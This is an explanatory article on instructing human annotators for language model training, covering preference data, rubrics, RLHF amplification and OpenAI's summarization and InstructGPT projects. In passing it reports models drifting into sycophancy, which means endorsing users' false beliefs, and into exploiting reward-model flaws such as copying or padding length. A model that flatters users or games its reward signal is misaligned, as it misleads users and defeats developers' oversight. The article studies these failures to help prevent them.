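# Instructing human annotators for language model training data: guidelines, examples, feedback and the biases that poor communication causes

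## Who writes and compares the answers, and why shared errors do not average out

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of existing writing. After this first stage of training, it can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably give people the answers they want. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the training that comes next, explains that developers cannot simply program this ability because nobody can write down a formula for success at many tasks. No calculation separates a funny reply from an unfunny one, for example, so developers turn to people.

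Annotators are the people AI developers pay to write, compare, rate or correct text for the further training of language models. Some companies call them labelers, raters or AI trainers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, employees working a second job in the evenings and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Schwartz's *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026), which relays a report by the news site 404 Media, likens OpenAI's AI trainers to the thousands of quality raters who help Google test its search results. Many annotators get their work through a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages them for an AI developer.

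Annotators follow written guidelines on what to judge or write and how to decide hard cases, usually along with examples, trial tasks and corrections. They know what the developer wants only through this material, so an unclear rule can lead many careful annotators to misread it in the same way, and the model then learns their mistake.

### What annotators produce

In the most direct task, the annotator receives a prompt, meaning a question or request to a chatbot, and writes the reply that the model ought to give. Prompts paired with such replies make up instruction data. The developer trains the model to imitate these replies by adjusting it until the annotator's words become a likely continuation of the prompt. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that this method supplies only good examples, so the model gets no signal about what to avoid.

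Comparison fills some of that gap. The annotator reads two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best one, and the records of these choices are called preference data. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing is much easier than writing. Someone who could never write a clear explanation of mortgages may still recognise one. But the choice is only relative. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that every answer may be wrong, and the chosen one just less wrong than the others.

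Developers usually train language models on preference data indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers to prompts, to give higher scores to the answers that annotators chose. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. The reward model saves a great deal of money by scoring answers that annotators never saw, but it also carries any flaw in their judgements over to all of those answers.

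Some annotators rate single answers, with a yes or no or on a scale such as 1 to 5. Ratings are simple to ask for, but Chaudhari and colleagues report that annotators often disagree and that the order in which answers appear can affect the ratings. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on comparisons between answers and keep ratings as supplementary information.

A newer task is to write the scoring criteria themselves. A list of criteria for judging an answer is a rubric, and Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way of turning one into a reward:

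reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Each s is the answer's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. Another model often assigns the scores. Writing rubrics by hand is slow. For *ClinConsensus (2026)*, a test of medical chatbots in Chinese, physicians wrote criteria for 2,500 cases, and about 42% of the criteria apply to only one case. To avoid this work, *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses models to draft the criteria, add missing ones and remove bad ones.

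Wording matters even more when annotators write scoring criteria than when they compare answers. An odd criterion affects every answer it scores, while an odd choice between two answers affects only one record, and other annotators may outvote it. A set of criteria can also skew training even if no single criterion is odd. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the weight in a set of rubrics was on criteria about whether an answer contained something. Longer answers met more of those criteria, so training made answers longer without anyone needing to ask for length.

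One job may combine several of these tasks. 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) describes the work of a writer given the pseudonym Katya. On her first project for the data vendor Mercor, several hundred people invented questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, then listed in detail what made an answer ideal. On her second project, she assessed real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

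### From an intention to a trained model

In an invented example, a developer hires 40 annotators to compare pairs of chatbot answers to personal finance questions. The project lead wants answers that people can act on, with a referral to a professional only where the question calls for one, such as a dispute with the tax authorities. In the guidelines, the lead reduces this to one line: "Prefer the more responsible answer." The lead knows the condition on referrals so well that they don't notice they have left it out.

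One annotator compares two answers to a user who asks whether to pay off a credit card at 22% interest or build up savings first. Both answers explain that the debt costs more than savings earn, and recommend keeping a small reserve and putting the rest towards the card. Answer B also ends with "consult an adviser". The annotator has to interpret the word "responsible" in the instruction, takes it to mean "cautious", and picks B. This is a reasonable reading, and more effort would not have produced a better one.

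Real annotators may have even less to go on. According to 凤凰网, nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for, and her managers referred only to "the client". This left her unable to guess what a rule should have been, which someone who knows its purpose can sometimes do.

More information is lost when the choice is recorded in the dataset. The annotator may have chosen on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better", but Lambert describes projects that reduce such a scale to a plain win or loss before they train the reward model. The dataset usually has no field for the reason behind the choice. Chaudhari and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a rejected joke about a profession. A sentence of explanation would have made the reason clear, but from the rejection alone a model could equally well infer that jokes are wrong, that jokes about professions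 are wrong, or that a joke should not involve individuals.

Answer B's win is ambiguous in the same way, since B might have won for its length, its tone or its last three words. When thousands of records come from people who all read "responsible" as "cautious", the winners share those last three words, and the reward model learns to score them higher. The language model then trains on that score. The data contain no trace of the mistake, so the developer could still find it only by asking the lead what the line in the guidelines was supposed to mean.

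### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Annotators also make ordinary mistakes because they skim, get tired, or click the wrong button. When these mistakes differ from person to person, they are random error, and the standard remedy is to have several people label each item and use the majority label.

Suppose that every item has one correct label out of two, and that three annotators work independently and are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single annotator. With eleven annotators, this rises to 92.2%.

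Errors are systematic when many annotators err in the same direction. Suppose all of them apply a wrong rule to 20% of the items. Someone who follows the rule perfectly gets all those items wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 80% however many people vote. The table combines both kinds of error. Annotators still slip 30% of the time, and a slip on an item where the wrong rule applies accidentally gives the correct label.

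| Annotators per item | Majority right, random error only | Majority right on the items under the wrong rule | Majority right overall, with the wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 67.0% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 75.3% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 0% | approaches 80% |

On the affected items, extra votes make matters worse. Voting removes slips, and slips were the only source of correct labels there.

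The agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same label, does not reveal a wrong rule either. In this example, two annotators agree on 58% of items (0.7² + 0.3²) whether the rule is right or wrong, and statistics that correct for chance agreement do not distinguish the two cases.

The error can bias the dataset even if only some of the 40 annotators misread the rule. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows that if a fraction f of the labels comes from people whose preference has shifted by an amount δ, the preference in the whole dataset shifts by f × δ. In the finance project, suppose half of the labels come from annotators who pick the answer with "consult an adviser" 70% of the time, and half from annotators who are indifferent to the phrase. The dataset will show a preference of 60%. The indifferent half dilutes the error,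 but collecting ten times as many labels from the same people would only measure the 60% more precisely.

People who work under the same conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey statistics. If annotators work in groups of n, and labels within a group have correlation ρ, then N annotators provide as much information as N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. At the same correlation, the 40 annotators of the finance project, treated as a single group, are equivalent to about 8.

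These correlations are illustrative, since no one has directly measured them among annotators who compare chatbot answers. The paper's hypothesis is also about distress and strain at work, and any argument it makes about guidelines is at most implicit. But the arithmetic is the same whatever causes the shift, and guidelines that every annotator reads seem a more likely cause of shared error than a mood that only some of them share.

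### How training enlarges a small preference

So far the damage equals the size of the error: a preference of 60% where there should have been 50%. Training can enlarge it. The usual starting point is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons, which links the scores r of two answers to the probability that a person will choose one over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

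The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula can also be inverted to convert a rate of choice into a difference in score. In the finance project, annotators choosing between otherwise equal answers pick the one containing "consult an adviser" 60% of the time. That rate corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405, which is the bonus the reward model learns to give the phrase.

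The language model then trains towards higher scores. If it chased the score alone, it could drift into strange text that happens to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The number beta sets the weight of that penalty. For a given reward model and a given beta, the best possible compromise has a known form:

p(answer) is proportional to p0(answer) × exp(r / beta)

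Here p0 is the answer's probability under the starting model. Dividing the bonus of 0.405 by beta = 0.1 gives an exponent of about 4.05, and exp(4.05) is about 57.7, so the odds of the phrase are multiplied by about 57.7. If the starting model used the phrase in 10% of answers, its odds rise from 1 to 9 to 57.7 to 9. The phrase then appears in about 86% of answers, even though four in ten annotators picked the answer without it.

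The size of the increase depends on beta and on how often the first model used the phrase. From a starting rate of 10%, the phrase would rise to only about 14% with beta = 1, to about 46% with beta = 0.2, and to more than 99% with beta = 0.05. A phrase that the first model used in one answer out of a thousand would reach about 5% with beta = 0.1.

The example also assumes that the reward model has enough data to fit the 60% exactly, that the bonus is the same for every question, and that training reaches the optimum. It further assumes that answers with the phrase are otherwise no better or worse than answers without it, both in the comparisons and in what the starting model writes. Real training stops before the optimum and uses a reward model that has learned from a limited number of comparisons, so the 86% illustrates the mechanism and should not be used as a forecast for any actual model.

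In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give a more general account of how optimisation affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user already believes, even when it is false. They prove that optimisation increases sycophancy exactly when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones, and they trace that condition to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the mistake. They then tested public reward models on questions to which they had added a user's false belief, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they let a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, more attempts increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Optimisation strengthens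 whatever the scores favour, so good guidelines are also worth the effort.

Other evidence covers the steps separately and is less clear. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection that developers have used to train widely used reward models. Where only one of two answers had a list-like structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. On new pairs that the researchers built to differ mainly in structure, models favoured the structured answer 89.5% of the time. The gap is weak evidence that the models amplified the annotators' preference, because the two figures come from different pairs and people who judged the new pairs mostly liked the structure as well. The reward models' preferences differed from theirs in only about 15% of cases. The evidence of amplification is stronger for technical jargon. Annotators had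 chosen the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time, yet on the new pairs the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

A 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the data. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one before and one after training on human preferences, and found that use of "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 times per million words. They then showed people pairs of research summaries, alike in content and length, one of which contained more of the words that the later version overuses, and asked only which summary they preferred overall. People chose the summary with more of those words in 52.4% of 4,039 judgements.

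Nobody checking annotators' work would notice a preference that small, yet in the idealised calculation above it would raise the share of answers containing a phrase from 10% to between 22 and 23%. The experiment does not prove that "nuanced" spread this way. The two versions of Llama also differ in other parts of their training, and when the wordier summary contained "nuanced" itself, participants chose it only 46.6% of the time. The overuse is not permanent either. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) now includes measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5, which overuses such words much less than its predecessors and uses "delve" less often than human authors do.

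None of these studies varied the clarity of the instructions, so although they make it credible that a small shared preference survives aggregation and grows in training, they don't show how often poor instructions create one. Chaudhari and colleagues write that failing to give annotators clear and unambiguous instructions can cause low-quality feedback and systematic bias, first in the feedback and then in the model. They report no experiment of their own, but cite Parmar and colleagues (2022) on instruction bias, in which annotators reproduce patterns from their instructions. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) repeat the claim in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also by citation. The sections that follow test this claim.

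## OpenAI's summarization projects: an omitted rule and its repair

In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI ran two projects that trained language models on annotators' choices between summaries. In the first, the model learned to copy sentences from the source text, and the annotators had not been told to penalize copying. For the second, the researchers overhauled how they briefed, checked and corrected annotators. Both models are obsolete, but the projects remain useful examples because the researchers published their guidelines, agreement rates and doubts about what had gone wrong.

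### The guidelines of 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks: continuing a passage of fiction cheerfully, continuing one with vivid physical detail, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles. For each item, an annotator read the text and picked the best of four outputs. The two fiction tasks went well with only 5,000 comparisons each. For summaries, the researchers collected up to 60,000.

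The researchers worked with the annotators through the data vendor Scale AI, and gave it written guidelines and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves. Scale taught the task to a few trusted annotators, had them label many items, and kept the items on which several of them agreed as test questions with known correct labels. It mixed these questions into the freelancers' work to estimate how reliable each freelancer was, and removed the freelancers who did badly.

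The guidelines for Reddit posts are only a few lines long. A good summary is "useful and a good summary in general", gives the important points accurately, and "makes sense on its own". A bad one "includes information that doesn't appear in the text". The version for news also lists as a fault any quotation that does not appear word for word in the article.

A copied sentence does well under these rules because it adds no information, usually stays true, and keeps any quotation verbatim. The rules didn't require fresh wording. Ziegler and colleagues write that they also told annotators to penalise redundancy, but that instruction isn't in the printed guidelines, so annotators presumably had to learn it from the examples.

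### A model that copied, and annotators who liked it

After training, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. The copying was somewhat selective. Summaries opened with the first three words of the post in 28.3% of all cases, but in only 0.2% of cases where the post began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "so".

The researchers then had three annotators judge each of 1,024 texts per dataset and counted the majority's choice.

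| Comparison | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model beats the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text beat the human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| Copying model beats the first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Copying model beats a version that copied less | 80% | 74% |

Unlike the heavy copier, the version that copied less was trained to imitate human-written summaries before it was trained on the annotators' choices. It copied whole sentences 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, so the gap in the guidelines did not make heavy copying inevitable. However, the gap left annotators free to reward copying, and they mostly preferred the heavy copier when they saw the two side by side.

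### Obedience or a shortcut

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is that annotators did as they were told. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, which the researchers confirmed by checking 30 summaries from each dataset. The copying model made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. The version that copied less did so in only 11 and 20, because it paraphrased badly and often mixed up names. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, OpenAI's 2019 announcement, hints at the same explanation when it says that annotators preferred copied sentences and that "we'd only asked them to ensure accuracy".

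The researchers doubted that accuracy could explain why annotators also rejected summaries written by people. They suspected that annotators were saving time by mainly looking for copying, because they could spot a copied sentence in moments but had to reread the source to check a paraphrase. A new rule would correct annotators who were following their instructions, but those who were skipping the reading would need better checks or less reason to hurry.

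In the second project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues again found that annotators preferred the opening of a news article to the human-written summary, so they looked at 143 of these judgements. In 20 of them, the opening had won by three points or more on a seven-point scale. Of the 20 losing summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article, so careful annotators had good reason to reject them. The summaries were highlights from news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline.

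The shortcut looks more plausible on Reddit, where the 2020 annotators rated copied openings poorly. In three published examples, the first two sentences of a post scored 3, 1 and 2 out of 7 overall, while the posters' own summaries scored 6, 6 and 7. One of the openings has a greeting to Reddit and a mention of a boyfriend, but ends before the problem is described. The 2019 annotators had preferred openings 97% of the time, although their guidelines asked for the important points. The comparison is loose, since the second project used two sentences instead of three and a filtered set of posts. Still, the lack of a rule about copying does not fully excuse the 2019 choices, which seem to go against the instruction to include the important points.

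### What the agreement rates reveal

The researchers measured agreement on a sample of 100 items, using summaries and continuations the model produced before training. Two people choosing at random among four options would agree 25% of the time.

| Who agrees on the best of four | Cheerful fiction | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and an annotator | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
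| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators, and Kaufmann and colleagues repeat this in their survey. The difference matters because the table allows a rough test of whether annotators were merely careless.

On Reddit summaries, researchers and annotators agree 38% of the time, whereas carelessness alone would give a rate of about 52%. This estimate assumes that an annotator judges as a researcher would with probability s and otherwise picks at random. Two researchers agree 36 points more often than chance, so a researcher and an annotator should exceed chance by 36s points, and two annotators by 36s². Two annotators exceed it by 21 points, so s² = 21/36 and s is about 0.76.

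For cheerful fiction, the same calculation predicts 47%, and the measured rate is 44%, well within the margin of error. So on fiction the annotators look as if they applied the researchers' standard with some random mistakes, while on summaries they seem to have shared a different standard, which is a systematic error. If the main text were right and the table had its first two rows swapped, the shared error would instead appear in the fiction task. The table is more likely to be right, since it reports each kind of pair separately and fits the annotators' preference for copied summaries, but 100 items is a small sample.

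### Why nobody caught it in time

Ziegler and colleagues collected labels while the model was training. Annotators received summaries from its latest version, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training. Scale had to check the annotators at the same pace, and by the time it spotted a poor one, some of that person's labels could already have been used to train the reward model. The researchers often discovered a fall in quality only after a training run was over, or well after. They concluded that they should collect labels in batches, with time for checks between rounds of training.

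The test questions were also a weak safeguard. They came from the model's output before training, so they looked less and less like the real work as the model changed, and an attentive freelancer could have learned to tell them apart. They probably also contained far less copying than the later summaries. The answer key recorded what several trusted annotators agreed on, so it would have preserved any misreading they shared.

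A programming error showed that annotators also had no way to report a problem during training. The guidelines for cheerful fiction told them to rate sexually explicit text very low. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, and the model soon wrote only explicit text, whatever opening it was given. The annotators were reading this output throughout, but the researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The researchers suggested giving annotators something like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to stop the production line.

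### The second briefing, step by step

For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting data in batches and managed the annotators themselves. According to OpenAI's announcement, the earlier annotators had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers found average. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour rather than by the number of summaries they compared, which removed one reason to take shortcuts.

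The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few annotators to do the same and discussed the disagreements before drafting guidelines for everyone else. When they later prepared a related task, in which annotators rated summaries from 1 to 7, they also had a small group try the draft guidelines and wrote a list of answers to the group's questions.

In the invented finance project, this step could have exposed the problem with "Prefer the more responsible answer" within an afternoon. The lead and two annotators would label 50 pairs, and the annotators would keep choosing answers that end with "consult an adviser" while the lead didn't. By asking them why, the lead would discover the missing condition on referrals before the other 38 annotators read the instruction.

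New annotators then went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Without the explanation, they would have had to infer the rule from the choice alone, as a reward model does. The researchers kept the annotators who met minimum requirements for speed and agreement with the researchers' choices.

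The guidelines named six qualities: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Annotators were to give more weight to the qualities higher on the list. The researchers admitted that they had no firm rule for trade-offs, and that annotators would learn to make them through practice and feedback. The published excerpt still has no rule against copying. If the new guidelines discouraged it, they did so indirectly, by having annotators judge whether a summary represented the post well and served the same purpose.

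During the main work, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This put them in the position of the intended reader, who has only the summary. Someone who has already read the post fills in what a vague summary leaves out and may not notice that it is vague. The annotators then read the post and compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

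Most comparisons went to just one annotator each, but 10–20% of each annotator's items came from a pool that others labelled too. The researchers used this overlap to measure agreement and showed annotators cases where they disagreed. A shared chat room let annotators ask questions and argue about hard comparisons among themselves. The researchers also held office hours and sometimes video calls with individuals to discuss disagreements. They occasionally relabelled items themselves to check how closely each annotator agreed with them. They dismissed the weakest performers and kept good annotators for the life of the project.

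They also watched for drift, a gradual change in how people apply the same rules. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one fixed model. Because the sources of the summaries stayed the same, annotators who began to favour one side more often would probably have changed their standards. How often they preferred each side stayed roughly constant.

The training data took annotators thousands of hours to produce, and the researchers say it also took a significant amount of their own time.

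### Agreement after the change

Annotators now agreed with researchers on 77% ± 2 of a set of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73% ± 4. The margins overlap, so this is not evidence that annotators understood the task better than the researchers did. The researchers estimated that annotators agreed with them slightly less often, 73% ± 3, across the data used to train the reward model. Individual rates ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best on the easiest.

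When researchers discussed a comparison with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that rise may be politeness, since a person who has just heard a colleague's argument no longer judges independently. But a rise this large suggests that many disagreements came from one person overlooking details that a conversation can point out.

Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. Where there were enough shared items, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If annotators erred independently and researchers were always right, three votes would have given about 81%. But researchers also err. If they are equally reliable, their 73% agreement with each other implies that each is right about 84% of the time, and the prediction falls to 78%. This is close to the observed 77%, so the errors that remained in the second project behave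 much like random error.

That may be why discarding weak labels did not help. When the researchers left out labels that annotators had given with low confidence, the reward model got worse. Those labels were less useful for training than confident ones, but still useful. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not help either. All these annotators had passed the training, however, so we can conclude little from this about labels from annotators who have misunderstood the task.

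Some pairs of summaries are also close in quality. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) contrasts two comparisons from this project. Annotators split 11 to 11 on one and were unanimous on the other. A low agreement rate may therefore reflect evenly matched summaries as much as confused annotators.

### Whether better communication made the difference

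The raw agreement rates from the two projects are not comparable, because guessing yields 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. A fairer measure is agreement above chance, as a share of the maximum possible above chance. For two researchers judging Reddit summaries, this was 48% in 2019 and 46% in 2020. For a researcher and an annotator, it rose from 17% (or 28%, using the figures in the 2019 paper's main text) to 54%. The researchers found the task about as hard as before, so the gain probably came from the annotators' side.

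The higher agreement may not have come from clearer communication. The second project selected annotators who agreed with researchers, which raises agreement even if nobody learns anything. It also excluded comparisons on which either person had no preference, and including them would have lowered the agreement rate. Hourly pay and slower batches may have led annotators to read more carefully, regardless of the guidelines.

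The summaries themselves are even weaker evidence, because in 2020 the researchers used much larger models and trained them on human-written summaries first. In 2019, that step was associated with far less copying, even under the old guidelines. Training on the annotators' choices no longer pushed the larger model towards copying, and by one measure, its summaries' word overlap with the post fell from 48.9% to 46.0%. But nobody knows how training on the old annotators' choices would have affected the new model.

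The new annotators had not learned to dislike copying itself, either. On one set of pairs, they chose the summary that shared more wording with the post 58% of the time, and the researchers chose it 62% of the time. The researchers had wanted annotators to stop treating copying as a sign of quality, which is harder to explain in written instructions than a ban on copying.

A proper test would give the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups, one with the short guidelines and one with the full training, and train the same model on each group's choices. Neither project did this. Together, the projects make it likely that the whole package of selection, pay, explanation and contact improved the labels, but they don't show how much each part contributed.

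### The next gap was length

Despite the careful process, the published guidelines did not explain how to weigh concision, fifth among the six qualities, against coverage. Annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, and the model's summaries grew to about the maximum length. OpenAI reports that the larger model's summaries beat human-written ones in 70% of comparisons, or 65% after a correction for length.

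Comparing annotators with researchers was unlikely to reveal the problem, because on one set of pairs annotators chose the longer summary 54% of the time and researchers 56%. The reward model favored longer summaries more strongly. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other annotators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

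Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) added the missing rule in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Annotators judged which of two summaries made better use of its length, so a 200-word summary no longer won just by containing more than a 100-word one. The researchers then found that length had an insignificant effect on quality, although the texts and models had also changed.

Many of the same annotators worked on this project, and the researchers added another way to correct mistakes. A second annotator often gave detailed feedback on a finished task, and the first could respond. A response can show that the reviewer misread the rule, or that the rule allows both readings. The researchers did not measure how much the exchange helped.

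OpenAI's researchers found that annotators agreed less when the text they judged a summary against was incoherent. That text could be incoherent because the model summarised a book in stages, and annotators at the later stages worked from its earlier summaries.

The guidelines for books also included a rule close to the one missing in 2019. Summaries were supposed to describe larger arcs and themes where possible instead of listing events, though annotators decided how much this should count. The finished summaries still often read like lists of events. Wu and colleagues thought more training on whole-book summaries might in theory fix this, but they had found training at that level difficult.

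## What written guidelines have to settle

In OpenAI's summarization projects, annotators had to decide for themselves whether copying should count against a summary and how much length should count in its favour. Guidelines exist to make such decisions in advance. They have to cover what the data are for, which user the annotator should imagine, what each criterion means, and which criterion takes priority when two conflict. They also have to cover how to handle ties, which items to skip, which facts to check and for how long, and where to take questions.

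### The annotator's opinion or the developer's rule

All of these decisions depend on whose judgement the labels should record. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive guidelines. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own views, as they would in a survey. Under prescriptive guidelines, they apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it.

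The right approach depends on what the data is for. A researcher who wants to know how much people differ over what is hateful needs descriptive guidelines, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends choosing by purpose, and suggests that a loose definition may even be preferable in a descriptive project.

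Some projects produce labels that neither show how opinions vary nor follow one rule consistently. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 collections of hateful or abusive text and could not clearly place two of them in either category. In one, annotators had 11 detailed criteria, but some left them to decide for themselves what counted as, for example, a "problematic" hashtag.

To illustrate the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All of them labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The posts were hard cases, on which three annotators in an earlier project had split two to one. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two groups answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?"

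| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| The question about criteria, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance: 0 means that people agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree. An agreement rate of 74% is poor here because chance alone would give about 67%. (The two columns together imply that annotators in the first two groups used one of the two labels about 80% of the time.)

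The one-sentence definition didn't help. It required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members, but it left annotators to decide what was abusive. Those who had only this definition disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their opinions, so they had probably relied on their opinions too. "Prefer the more responsible answer", the line from the invented finance project, has the same weakness.

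The experiment has two limits. According to the printed prompts, the researchers asked the group with detailed guidelines, but not the group with the short definition, to judge objectively and disregard their feelings. That request may explain some of the improvement, though probably not much, since it doesn't tell annotators how to decide borderline cases. More importantly, the researchers measured only agreement, which would also be high under a badly written rule.

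For most chatbot training, prescriptive guidelines are better for accuracy, safety and anything else the developer has a policy on. Descriptive guidelines suit questions about what users enjoy or find offensive, but they require the developer to decide whose opinions matter, recruit enough of those people and keep their individual answers. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per item. One study they cite used 641 annotators to label only 15 items.

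The choice also changes what a disagreement between annotators means. Under prescriptive guidelines, it shows that someone misapplied a rule or that the rule is inadequate, and the project lead should find out which. Under descriptive guidelines, it may be what the project set out to measure.

### Ranking the criteria: InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a model meant to follow users' instructions. About 40 annotators, chosen mostly through a screening test, wrote and ranked answers to many kinds of requests, from stories to summaries, so rules about summaries alone would not have been enough.

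Under the published guidelines, answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless, and each criterion comes with a definition and examples. A helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly, and doesn't assume that "the president" means the American one. A truthful answer corrects a false premise instead of hedging. A harmless answer gives no bad real-world advice.

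In most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness. Annotators prefer the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a "high stakes domain" such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. If two answers are about equally helpful but are untruthful or harmful in different ways, annotators give the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt the user. If they can't tell which that is, they mark a tie.

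Under these rules, an annotator comparing two answers about a loan application must prefer the more truthful one even if it is much less helpful. For everyday requests, the result depends on what "much" and "slightly" mean, which the guidelines don't define. For borderline cases, annotators ask themselves, as a last test, which answer they would prefer to get from a customer assistant. This descriptive question at the end of a prescriptive document is a sensible way to handle cases that no rule covers, but the labels then record the annotators' own tastes. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers. The annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

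This ranking applied only to the final evaluation. Annotators had put helpfulness first when producing the training data, so OpenAI trained the model under one order of priorities and evaluated it under another. The finished model usually did what users asked even where that could cause harm, as one would expect from the training order, though nobody tested the connection. Either order can be reasonable, since a chatbot's risks depend on its use, but annotators can't tell which one applies unless the guidelines state it.

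In a survey, all 19 annotators who responded agreed that the instructions made their task clear. This is weak evidence that they understood it, because an annotator who misreads "responsible" as "cautious" would also find the instruction clear.

Even carefully written guidelines can contain a contradiction. Under OpenAI's separate guidelines for judging toxic language, annotators rated how plausibly an answer continued a passage, from 1 (not at all plausible) to 7 (excellent). Further down, the same guidelines give two plausible answers a score of 2. The number is probably left over from an earlier scale that ended at 2. Most readers would guess this, but the mistake shows why someone should reread the whole document whenever one part of it changes.

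OpenAI has since written far more detailed rules. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* describes the first version of the company's Model Spec, published in 2024, as guidelines for human annotators. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that broad goals such as helping users and preventing harm cannot settle what to do when they conflict, and it assigns each instruction a level of authority. InstructGPT's annotators had the same problem when the three adjectives they were given conflicted.

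### Splitting "good" into separate rules: Sparrow

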